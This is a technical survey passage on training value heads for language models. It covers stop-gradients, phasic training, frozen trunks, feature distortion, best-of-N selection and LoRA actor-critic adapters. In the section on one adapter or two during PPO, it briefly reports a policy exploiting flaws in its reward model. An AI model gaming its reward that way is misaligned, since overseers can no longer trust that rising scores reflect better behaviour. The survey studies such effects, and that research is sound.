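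Robot models show more clearly when blocking the gradient does harm. These models often combine a pretrained vision-language model, which reads images and text, with a new network called an action expert, which outputs precise movements. The action expert is not a value head, but it raises the same question because it sends the gradient of a regression loss into a trunk that also learns by next-token prediction. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the gradient from an untrained expert slowed training and made robots worse at following instructions. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Driess and colleagues blocked the gradient and trained the trunk to predict the same movements written as tokens, so that it still learned about movement.

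Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to drive, with and without the stop-gradient and with and without the token loss, and measured how far its planned path was from the real one. When the model also learned to predict movements as tokens, blocking the expert's gradient made little difference. Without the token loss, blocking it made the error about a third larger, on both ordinary and unusual scenes. The result was similar whether they trained the two parts together from the start or trained one first.

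In a driving simulator, where the model's mistakes affected what it saw next, letting the gradient through took cars about 17% further along their routes when the token loss was used and 40% further when it wasn't. The token loss was therefore only a partial substitute for what the trunk would have learned from the expert.

How much blocking the gradient hurts a value head probably depends on the text loss. A policy loss already favours features that distinguish good responses from bad ones, so the trunk may learn much of what the value head needs. Next-token prediction on general text favours those features less. The closest equivalent to training on the movement tokens would be a next-token loss on a short verdict after each response, such as "correct" or "incorrect".

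### Training in separate phases

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), by Cobbe and colleagues, lets the value loss train the trunk while a penalty limits changes to the policy. It normally uses two networks, one with the policy and an auxiliary value head, and the other with a value function that supplies the advantages. Training alternates between two phases.

1. In the policy phase, the agent plays, and the PPO loss trains the policy for one pass over the new data. The separate value network also trains for one pass. The system stores the game states and their value targets, and then repeats this procedure until it has done so 32 times.
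2. In the auxiliary phase, the system first records the current policy's probabilities for all the stored states. It then makes six passes over the data, training the policy network on the value targets while penalising any change in those probabilities. The separate value network gets extra training as well.

The loss for the policy network in the auxiliary phase is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2\big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

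The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities π have moved from the recorded ones, and $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ was 1. This cloning penalty and its gradient are zero at the start of the phase, so the first update follows the value loss alone. In later updates, the penalty pulls the probabilities back towards the recorded ones if they have moved. Changes to the trunk that leave the probabilities the same do not increase the penalty, so the value loss can improve the features without changing the agent's behaviour.

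The auxiliary phases are rare but large. With the published settings, a run of 100 million game steps contains about 48 of them. Each makes 3,072 updates to the policy network, compared with 256 in the policy phase before it. The cloning penalty therefore has to preserve the policy through many updates, and it does not seem to remove the interference completely. When Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of policy iterations between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32, performance suffered if the phases came too often. They suspect that each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy a little.

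They also built a version with a single network, which is closer to a language model with a value head. A stop-gradient keeps the value loss out of the shared layers during the policy phase, and the value loss then trains the whole network during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as the one with two networks, with about half the parameters. Blocking the gradient did not turn out to be a major problem, although the team had worried that the value head would learn too little during the policy phase.

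PPG may outperform PPO for at least two reasons, since it both reduces interference and trains the value function for longer. Cobbe and colleagues think that on Procgen the shared features mattered more. When they moved the value network's extra training from the auxiliary phase to the policy phase, the results were only slightly worse.

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* protects both outputs of a single network. Its auxiliary phase resembles PPG's, but in the policy phase it penalises changes in the value predictions instead of training them on new returns:

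$$C_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v - v_{\text{old}})^2\big]$$

The value function therefore learns less often but from more data each time. Its predictions lagged behind the agent's improvement early in training, and it was less prone to memorising individual game states than PPG's value network. However, this penalty sends a gradient into the trunk during the policy phase, so keeping the old value predictions can hold back the policy's learning.

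All these experiments used games and a policy loss. In a language model, the cloning penalty would take more memory and compute because it compares probabilities for a whole vocabulary instead of a few game actions. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the probabilities for one 1,000-token response would take about 100 megabytes. Developers could instead save a copy of the model at the start of each auxiliary phase and recompute the probabilities, which would require extra memory and another forward pass. The penalty would also preserve the model's behaviour only on the kinds of text in the stored data. If that data contained only maths solutions, the value loss could still damage the model's ability to write a letter.

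## Freezing the base model and training only the value head

Freezing the language model and training only the value head leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged for every prefix, but the head can only use information that the hidden states already contain.

Freezing suits a model whose text training is over. If a policy loss still has to train the trunk, a developer can instead stop the value gradient from reaching it, or attach the value head to a separate frozen copy of the model, which takes extra memory. Most of the language-model experiments below use finished models, with no text loss alongside the value loss.

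Freezing the trunk also means training takes less compute, because the system can compute the hidden states once, store them and train the head on the stored vectors. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 10,000 stored examples in 33 seconds on one GPU, while a 2-billion-parameter reward model with low-rank adapters took 79 minutes. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) retrains a linear head on a frozen Gemma 2 model for 50 random seeds to compare ways of choosing which responses to label.

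### What a head can extract from the hidden state

A hidden state can contain the information needed to judge an answer in a form that a linear head cannot use. Suppose a model is solving addition problems in which the next digit should be 4 or 5. One entry of the hidden state, *a*, is +1 if the correct digit is 4 and −1 if it is 5. Another, *b*, is +1 if the model wrote 4 and −1 if it wrote 5.

| Correct digit | Written digit | *a* | *b* | Target value |
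|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A linear head predicts $w_1a + w_2b + c$. Its predictions for the two right answers sum to $2c$, and so do its predictions for the two wrong ones. If all four cases are equally common, the best it can do is predict 0.5 every time, even though $a$ and $b$ together determine the target exactly.

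A nonlinear head solves the problem with two hidden units:

$$v = \tfrac12\big[\max(0,\,a+b) + \max(0,\,-a-b)\big]$$

This equals 1 when the entries match and 0 when they don't. A linear head would also work if it read from a layer that had already computed the product *ab*, since the target is then ½ + ½*ab*. That layer may lie below the top of the network, because the final layers prepare the next-token scores and may discard a comparison that those scores don't need. If the final hidden state is identical for a right and a wrong answer, no head that reads only that state can tell them apart, however large it is, but a head that reads an earlier layer might.

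The same applies to next-token prediction. *AdaDecode* (2025) trains new language-modelling heads on the middle layers of a frozen model, on the premise that these layers may already contain enough information to predict the next token, but in a form the original head cannot use.

Several experiments have looked for the best layer to attach the value head to. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text as input. The best layer was 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion one, and 12 below in the models with 8 and 32 billion. For the 4-billion model, moving the head down from the last layer raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Trying 540 combinations of learning rate and other training settings made almost no difference.

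The layer mattered less in *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), which used a small transformer as a nonlinear head to judge maths solutions. The final layer was competitive, though nearby layers sometimes matched or beat it, and combining the last four gave the best ranking overall. This may be because a nonlinear head can recover information from the final layer that a linear head would need an earlier layer to get, but the two projects also used different tasks and models.

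Even a well-placed linear head can miss useful information. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues' head scored 59.9% on their largest model. The same frozen model scored 64.6% when they prompted it to write a judgement, which lets it do much more computation before answering.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

If the hidden states are not good enough, the obvious alternative is to train the trunk too. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can improve predictions on familiar data but worsen them on unfamiliar data. They call the cause feature distortion.

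A network with three weights is enough to show how it happens. Its trunk computes one feature from two inputs, and its head multiplies that feature by *w*:

$$v = w\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Suppose the target is $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The new head starts at $w = 0$. All the training examples, such as the input $(1, 0)$ with target 1, have $x_2 = 0$.

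With the trunk frozen, the head learns *w* = 1, which gives the right answer for every input. If the trunk trains as well, $b_2$ never changes, because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$. The other two weights grow together until $wb_1 = 1$. With very small gradient descent steps, $b_1^2 - w^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at *w* ≈ 0.79 and $b_1$ ≈ 1.27. The network fits the training data perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

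The problem came from the value head's poor initialization. While the head was still learning, its errors also changed the trunk, but only in how it handled inputs like those in the training data. Initializing the head at zero, as Ziegler and colleagues did, does not prevent this.

The remedy is to train the head first with the trunk frozen, and then train both. In the example, the first stage ends at *w* = 1 with no error, so the second stage changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains after the first stage, so the second stage still changes the trunk, but less than training both from the start would.

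Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on image classification. For example, they trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs and paintings of the same kinds of object. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

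Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone, even when the team used the unfamiliar data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. The damage was therefore not ordinary overfitting that stopping earlier would have fixed. On one dataset, full fine-tuning shifted the features by 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, while training the head first cut both shifts to about 0.001. The small gap between 0.0188 and 0.0167 only modestly supports the idea that uneven movement causes the errors, but the success of the head-first method is stronger evidence.

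These experiments measured the accuracy of the new output. In a language model, the second stage would also change the text, so training the head first loses freezing's guarantee that the text stays exactly the same. Smaller changes to the features should do less damage, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't check this because their models had no text output.

### Why a frozen reward model did worse

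Yang and colleagues' frozen reward model did worse than plain fine-tuning on familiar comparisons (63.8% against 72.1%). With a large training set, it also did worse on unfamiliar ones.

The most likely reason is that the hidden states were less suitable for the task. In the image experiments, a linear head on frozen features came within about 2 points of full fine-tuning on familiar data. The frozen reward model was 8 points behind despite having a nonlinear head, and ten times as many comparisons did not improve it. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they switched to weaker pretrained features, with full fine-tuning scoring 71% on unfamiliar images and the head alone 66%.

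Yang and colleagues' unfamiliar test data may also have been closer to their training data. Both consisted of comparisons of assistant responses, so the shift was probably smaller than one from sketches to photographs. When Kumar and colleagues tested on images collected in almost the same way as the training set, full fine-tuning beat training only the head by 92.3% to 82.7%. Yang and colleagues' low-rank adapters may also have reduced the distortion.

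Nobody seems to have separated these explanations. One useful test would be to attach the head to several different layers of the frozen model, since Li and colleagues' result suggests the last layer may have been a poor choice. Another would be to train the reward head first and the trunk afterwards.

### Choosing among several answers

Frozen models have done better at recognising correct answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers and a value head picks one. The head can reuse the hidden states the model computed while writing, so scoring adds very little computation.

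Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, built a linear head of this kind. For each token *t*, it takes the hidden states from all the layers and produces a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score for the whole answer is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

The weights let the head emphasise informative tokens, such as those around the final answer. The head has 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, depending on the language model. For each dataset, the team trained it on 6,000 problems, with eight generated answers per problem, each labelled right or wrong.

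They compared it with EurusRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, after fine-tuning EurusRM-7B on the same answers. The table shows how often the selected answer was right, averaged over three language models and over selection from 4, 16 and 64 answers.

| Test | Fine-tuned 7B reward model | Linear head on frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 67.9% | 72.8% |
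| Code comprehension | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag | 77.8% | 80.8% |

On MATH, a single answer was right 45.7% of the time on average, so the linear head raised accuracy by about 12 points. The difference on GSM8K is too small to mean much with only 500 test problems.

The comparison does not show that freezing is better than fine-tuning, because the two methods had different inputs. The reward model had only the text of each answer, while the linear head had the internal states of the model that wrote it. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model with small low-rank adapters rather than in full. A fairer test would train a copy of the answering model on the same labels, updating all its weights.

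*HSRM* gives more evidence that the input matters. Li and Zhu's verifier has about 2 million parameters and takes the hidden state at the end of each reasoning step as input. They tested it on four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and four sets of maths problems. It matched or beat a text-based verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations. It nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K, but fell behind on harder problems, especially those from the AIME competition.

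Li and Zhu also measured how often a right answer outscored a wrong one to the same problem. This is a stricter test than predicting correctness across many problems, where a head can score well by detecting which problems are hard. A text-only version of their verifier scored 51.9%, barely better than guessing and much worse than every version that used hidden states.

A correctness head can also save computation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used one to check a model's intermediate answers and stop the reasoning once the head predicted that an answer was correct. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 24% with no loss of accuracy.

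However, Li and colleagues found that their heads' rankings on a reward benchmark did not predict how useful the heads were for best-of-N selection. When a head beat a majority vote by 7 to 11 points, choosing the answer the frozen model rated most likely worked just as well and required no training.

### Retraining only the top layers

Training the last few layers of the trunk along with the value head changes the text the model generates if the language-modelling head also uses those layers. To avoid this, developers can copy those layers and train the copy with the value head as a separate branch. The original layers still produce the text, and both branches use the same output from the lower layers, so the system runs the lower layers only once.

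Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested this design for detecting harmful requests to a Claude model. Retraining a copy of just the last layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that needed a quarter of the main model's computation, while the extra layer needed about 4% by their illustrative estimate. Linear heads on the frozen model performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2%, and the head that needed the least computation added almost none.

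Training the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain, and a fully trained model was only slightly better. The branch was trained to predict a verdict in words, so a value head with a numerical target might need a different number of layers.

The results also partly resemble those of Kumar and colleagues. On the test set, which contained new kinds of attack, the partly trained classifiers did as well as fully trained ones that had a much lower loss on familiar data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model underneath helped the partly trained classifiers generalise. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) also froze lower layers to preserve general language features, but did not measure the effect of freezing separately.

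### Guiding the text as the model writes

A value head can influence the output without changing any of the language model's weights. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) describes a way to adjust the probability of each possible next token *k*:

$$p_{\text{guided}}(k) \propto p(k)\,e^{\beta V(k)}$$

Here *V*(*k*) is the predicted value of the text with *k* added, and β sets the strength of the guidance. The published formula also subtracts the value of the text so far, but that value is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out.

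Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, and the value head predicts values of 0.9 for "4" and 0.1 for "5". With β = 2, the probability of "4" rises to 0.88. If the value head is attached to the model itself, the trunk has to process each candidate token before the head can score it, so a practical system would consider only the few most likely tokens. The paper's other method saves computation by generating several longer chunks and continuing from those with the highest values.

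While guidance is on, the text is no longer guaranteed to match what the original model would produce. Setting β to 0 restores the original model exactly. A large β makes errors in the value head more harmful, because the system will favour any token whose value the head overestimates.

Some heads of this kind need information from outside the model. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) trains a small critic on a language model's internal outputs and a running measure of how much of a safety limit the response has used. In *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (2026), a frozen 70-billion-parameter Llama model feeds its hidden states back in as input for several steps, and a smaller model scores these steps to guide the Llama model before it writes any code.

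### When freezing is enough

The prediction target seems to matter most. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model on two sorts of comparison. On pairs of a caption and an altered copy, for instance with the colour of a fence changed, a frozen model with a linear head did as well as full fine-tuning. But on 15,000 curated comparisons of responses, training the whole model raised accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. A model that can describe an image probably already represents whether a colour is right. People's preference between two responses depends on several qualities at once, and the model may not have combined them in a way that a linear head can use.

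A head on a frozen model can sometimes learn preferences, though. Sun and colleagues compared a head of under 600,000 parameters, trained on the hidden states of a frozen Gemma-2B, with a Gemma-2B reward model trained through low-rank adapters. They took the labels from an existing reward model and deliberately made some of them wrong. The frozen model matched the trained one throughout when judging harmlessness, but fell behind when judging helpfulness as the labels became more numerous and more accurate.

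With few or unreliable labels, the frozen model was as good or better. The experiments used 500 to 10,000 comparisons, and in the noisiest condition about 45% of the labels were wrong. A small head has less capacity to fit such errors than a trainable trunk does. *Parameter-Efficient Quality Estimation via Frozen Recursive Models* (2026) suggests the same explanation for its results on predicting translation quality. Training 7 million weights on top of a frozen encoder gave a rank correlation of 0.370 with the true scores, and training 262 million weights, including the encoder, gave 0.369.

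The quality of the frozen model matters too. With a weaker encoder, the translation system's correlation fell to 0.297. In *OR Else* (2026), a head with about a million parameters on a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 60–61% accuracy on the 8,000 comparisons it had trained on. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits may also have contributed to the low accuracy. Li and colleagues got better results with larger frozen models on all three of their benchmarks. It is still unclear whether the gap between frozen and fully trained models closes as models get larger, because the direct comparisons on preferences mostly used models of about 2 billion parameters.

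Another option is to freeze a model that has already learned the target. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) first trains a complete reward model, then freezes its trunk and updates only the head during reinforcement learning. The trunk has already adapted to human preferences, so the head has much less left to learn.

Checking how accuracy changes with more data can help developers decide whether to collect more labels or change the setup. Guo and colleagues' correctness head was still improving at 6,000 problems, so more labels would probably have helped. If accuracy has levelled off below what the application needs, as it did for Yang and colleagues' frozen reward model, reading from a different layer or using a nonlinear head is worth trying before training the trunk, because neither can degrade the model's text.

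## Low-rank adapters for the policy and the value function

Because a low-rank adapter leaves the trunk's original weights fixed, switching it off restores the original model exactly.

### Two adapters on one base

LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* in the trunk with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is small, and the constant α scales the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, *A* and *B* have 65,536 weights each, so training updates 131,072 weights instead of about 16.8 million. *B* normally starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until the first update.

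An actor and a critic can each have an adapter on the same frozen base:

$$W_{\text{actor}} = W + B_\pi A_\pi, \qquad W_{\text{critic}} = W + B_V A_V$$

(The scaling factor is left out here.) The policy loss depends only on the actor's adapter and the value loss only on the critic's, so they share no trainable weights and the angle between their gradients no longer matters. The critic still influences the actor through the advantages.

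This arrangement also saves memory. If the base has both a language-modelling head and a reward head, and the system keeps these original heads, switching off the adapters recovers the frozen reference model and the reward model that PPO also needs. The language-modelling head then gives the reference probabilities, and the reward head gives the scores.

The actor and critic can also share one adapter, but then both losses train the same weights again. Low rank can also create a conflict that full training would not have. Suppose adding 1 to the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix reduces the policy loss, and adding 1 to the bottom-right entry reduces the value loss. Full training can make both changes, but together they form a matrix of rank 2, so an adapter of rank 1 can make only one of them, or a compromise that also alters the other two entries. A higher rank makes this conflict less likely.

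### Training both heads first

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, tested both designs on Llama 7B and OPT 1.3B. They began with a stage called Hydra-SFT, which trained all the weights on two losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}}(x, y^{+}) + 0.1\,L_{\text{pair}}(x, y^{+}, y^{-})$$

The text loss here is next-token prediction on the preferred response. When a prompt had several ranked responses, the team used only pairs that included the best one, so the model never learned to imitate a worse one. The table compares the joint model with separate language and reward models on validation data. Lower perplexity is better.

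| Model and data | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, joint | Reward accuracy, separate | Reward accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, instructions | 1.48 | 1.47 | 93.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 7B, assistant dialogues | 1.33 | 1.33 | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 7B, Reddit summaries | 2.69 | 2.69 | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 7B, Stack Exchange | 2.08 | 2.10 | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| OPT 1.3B, instructions | 1.71 | 1.66 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
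| OPT 1.3B, assistant dialogues | 2.00 | 1.72 | 77.8% | 81.0% |

The reward loss did not visibly harm next-token prediction, and reward accuracy improved in five of the six cases. However, the joint and separate runs used different training settings. For OPT on assistant dialogues, the joint run's learning rate was 50 times higher, which may explain its much lower perplexity.

When GPT-4 graded the models' own responses, the joint model matched the ordinary fine-tuned model at 7 billion parameters but did worse at 1.3 billion, despite its lower perplexity. Most of the gap came from one of the two datasets, where the joint model won 36.6% of direct comparisons and lost 52.2%. On the other, it won 44.0% and lost 45.0%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity for both tasks. This is plausible, but two datasets and unmatched settings are not enough to establish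 it.

### One adapter or two during PPO

The second stage used PPO, so a policy loss replaced the text loss. Hydra-PPO added two adapters to the jointly trained model, one for the actor and one for the critic. Joined Hydra-PPO (J-Hydra-PPO) used one adapter for both. A third method, LoRA-PPO, started from the ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the critic in a separate network. Every adapter had rank 128 and covered all the linear layers.

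The table gives each method's average win rate against the other four, with ties counted as half a win. The Llama figures cover four datasets, and the OPT figures cover two.

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (text loss only) | 48.55 | 49.08 |
| Hydra-SFT (text and reward losses) | 48.50 | 43.49 |
| LoRA-PPO (separate networks) | 50.68 | 56.60 |
| J-Hydra-PPO (one shared adapter) | 46.50 | 47.49 |
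| Hydra-PPO (two adapters) | 55.52 | 52.33 |

Using separate adapters for the policy and the value function beat sharing one adapter by 9.0 points at the larger model size and 4.8 at the smaller. Both methods started from the same weights and used the same reward model, a control that Stiennon and colleagues do not report for their comparison of full networks. The gap between LoRA-PPO and Hydra-PPO is weaker evidence about sharing, because those two methods had different starting models and reward models. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hydra-PPO scored lower than LoRA-PPO but gained more over its starting model (8.8 points against 7.5).

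With Llama, J-Hydra-PPO, the version with the shared adapter, did slightly better than Hydra-SFT on three datasets and narrowly beat Hydra-PPO in direct comparison on assistant dialogues. Its average fell because of Stack Exchange, where its win rate dropped from 53.2 to 40.4 and the model began to repeat its answers.

LoRA-PPO also became repetitive on Stack Exchange, so repetition alone doesn't prove interference, but the reward scores suggest that the two models had different problems. The reward model scored LoRA-PPO's answers above those of its starting model 89.8% of the time, while GPT-4 slightly preferred the starting model, so the policy was probably exploiting flaws in its reward model. J-Hydra-PPO's answers won only 45.6% of the same kind of reward-model comparison and lost 54.0%. Its training failed to raise even the reward it was meant to increase, which fits interference or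 unstable training better.

A shared adapter has half as many trainable weights as two separate ones, which confounds the comparison. The difference probably matters little, because a rank-128 adapter on all the linear layers of Llama 7B already has roughly 320 million weights. A run with one shared adapter of rank 256 would control for it.

A more serious concern is that some of the advantage of two adapters may come from having two learning rates, which a shared adapter cannot offer. Hydra-PPO could train its critic more slowly than its actor, and on the instruction data with Llama the actor's rate was 100 times the critic's. J-Hydra-PPO had a single rate for both, plus a multiplier on the value loss, set to 0.1 or 3. It was also highly unstable and took several attempts to tune.

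GPT-4 graded answers to 500 validation prompts per dataset on a scale from 0 to 9, three times each. The team graded answers individually because GPT-4's preference between two answers often flipped when their order was swapped. With 500 prompts, a single comparison has a standard error of about 2 points, so sampling of prompts is unlikely to explain a 9-point average gap, but PPO results also vary between training runs. The team cut off each answer at the first repeated five-token phrase before grading. This removed the worst of the repetition, so the grades may understate the damage to the text.

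Both shared and separate adapters are still in use. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) trains a Mistral model with PPO, using one rank-16 adapter and a value head on the same trunk. *The Time Value of Evolution* (2026) puts the actor and critic in separate adapters of about 409 million weights each, on a frozen base of 8.19 billion, although its actor chooses among three actions instead of writing text.

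### Sharing an adapter among several roles

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of shared and separate adapters in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, using models that play several roles in one system. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths and programming, with either one rank-64 adapter shared by all roles or a separate one for each type of role. In one of their three workflows, three copies of the model each solve a problem and a fourth call combines their answers. They used GRPO, which has no value head, so any conflict was between policy losses.

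Separate adapters learned faster and usually reached a higher peak. In the voting workflow on maths, they made almost no difference at 0.6 billion parameters (28.5% against 28.3%), but they led 50.9% to 46.5% at 1.7 billion and 68.2% to 59.4% at 4 billion.

Zeng and colleagues traced much of the shared adapter's slower learning to an imbalance in how much each role contributed to the gradient. Training averaged each output's loss over its own tokens, and the role that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs than the roles that solved the problems, so it contributed far more than its share. When the team reweighted the losses by output length in one voting run, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as separate adapters and reached about the same peak performance.

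The reweighted run also declined after its peak, as the separate adapters had. When the adapters were separate, the adapter shared by the three solvers took three optimiser steps for each step of the decision adapter, and its outputs became less stable over time. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline. Separate adapters therefore remove the need to balance the losses, but each still needs a suitable amount of training.

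Each configuration had only one run, and the separate adapters had more parameters in total. Still, a shared adapter may do badly simply because its loss weights were poorly chosen. That might be true of J-Hydra-PPO too, although its developers did vary the weight on the value loss.

### Memory, time and the second pass

Santacroce and colleagues measured memory and speed for Llama 7B on Stack Exchange, using 80 GB GPUs. The figure for full PPO is an estimate scaled up from a smaller model.

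| Method | Batch size per GPU | Memory for models | Total memory | Generation and scoring, per sample | Weight update, per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO | 1 | 112 GB | 220 GB | – | – |
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s |
| J-Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 4.63 s | 0.38 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s |

LoRA-PPO holds four models in memory, while the Hydra methods hold one. Hydra-PPO takes 6.47 seconds per sample in total, 65% less than LoRA-PPO's 18.75, mainly because the freed memory allows a batch four times as large.

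The second adapter adds only 1.6 gigabytes of model memory, but it makes training about 29% slower than with a shared adapter. With a shared adapter, the value head can use the hidden states the model computes while generating the response, whereas with two adapters the system has to switch to the critic's adapter and process the prompt and response again. The update is also slower because the actor and the critic each need their own forward and backward pass. These extra passes would explain a doubling of the update time, but not the whole fourfold difference in the table.

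The critic cannot reuse the actor's cached attention keys and values, because its own adapter produces different ones. A transformer stores these for earlier tokens so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. In PPO, the separate critic pass adds little overhead, because the critic can process all the positions of a finished response at once. Tree search adds more, since every candidate step has to pass through the model under both adapters and the system must maintain two caches. Restricting the adapters to the upper layers would let the actor and critic share a cache for the layers below.

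Using adapters doesn't slow an ordinary chatbot after training, because developers can discard the critic and add the actor's *BA* to *W* once, which leaves a model of the original size.

### What low rank costs under a language-modelling loss

Separate adapters protect the actor from the value loss, but they also limit what the actor can learn. Biderman, Portes and colleagues measured this limit on Llama-2-7B, an old model, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained it with next-token prediction on code or maths, either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or by fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. The table shows each method's best score on the new skill (HumanEval for code and GSM8K for maths) and its average on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. LoRA scores use rank 256 unless marked.

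| Training | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

LoRA fell well short of full training in continued pretraining but roughly matched it in instruction tuning. At the more usual rank of 16, however, it reached only 35.8% on code instructions after four passes over the data. Full training also changed the weights by matrices whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical adapter, which may explain part of the gap.

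LoRA preserved much more general ability than full fine-tuning when the new task was code, but hardly any more when it was maths. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so the benefit does not come only from learning less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA could forget more. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning for safety lowered reasoning accuracy, whereas LoRA made models about as safe and mostly preserved their reasoning. Freezing the base weights does not prevent forgetting while the adapter is active. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), models trained with ordinary LoRA lost a substantial amount of their earlier ability, and penalising changes to the adapter recovered about 4 percentage points.

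### What it costs under a policy loss

Reinforcement learning seems to need far less adapter capacity than next-token training. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when Llama 3.1 8B learned maths from right-or-wrong rewards. The lab had expected this because of how little information the rewards provide. A next-token loss provides new information at every token, but a policy loss provides it only through the advantage, which carries roughly one bit per response. About 10,000 problems with 32 responses each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, fewer than the 3 million weights in a rank-1 adapter for this model.

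The training method had no critic, but the same count of information should apply to a value loss if the only reward is a right-or-wrong score at the end, because the critic then learns from the same bit. Even if an adapter has room to store that information, a small change to the trunk may not be enough to turn its features into accurate predictions.

The lab's result depended on the training setup. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full training, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other layers, even when the number of weights was the same. In supervised training, LoRA also did worse than full training on large datasets and with large batches.

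Several other results support the view that LoRA can perform about as well as full training. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a test of PPO on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that was competitive with the best comparable models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a LoRA variant that can compress a policy update to a single trainable number.

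A higher rank can even be harmful. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on hard maths problems with GRPO, varying only the rank.

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

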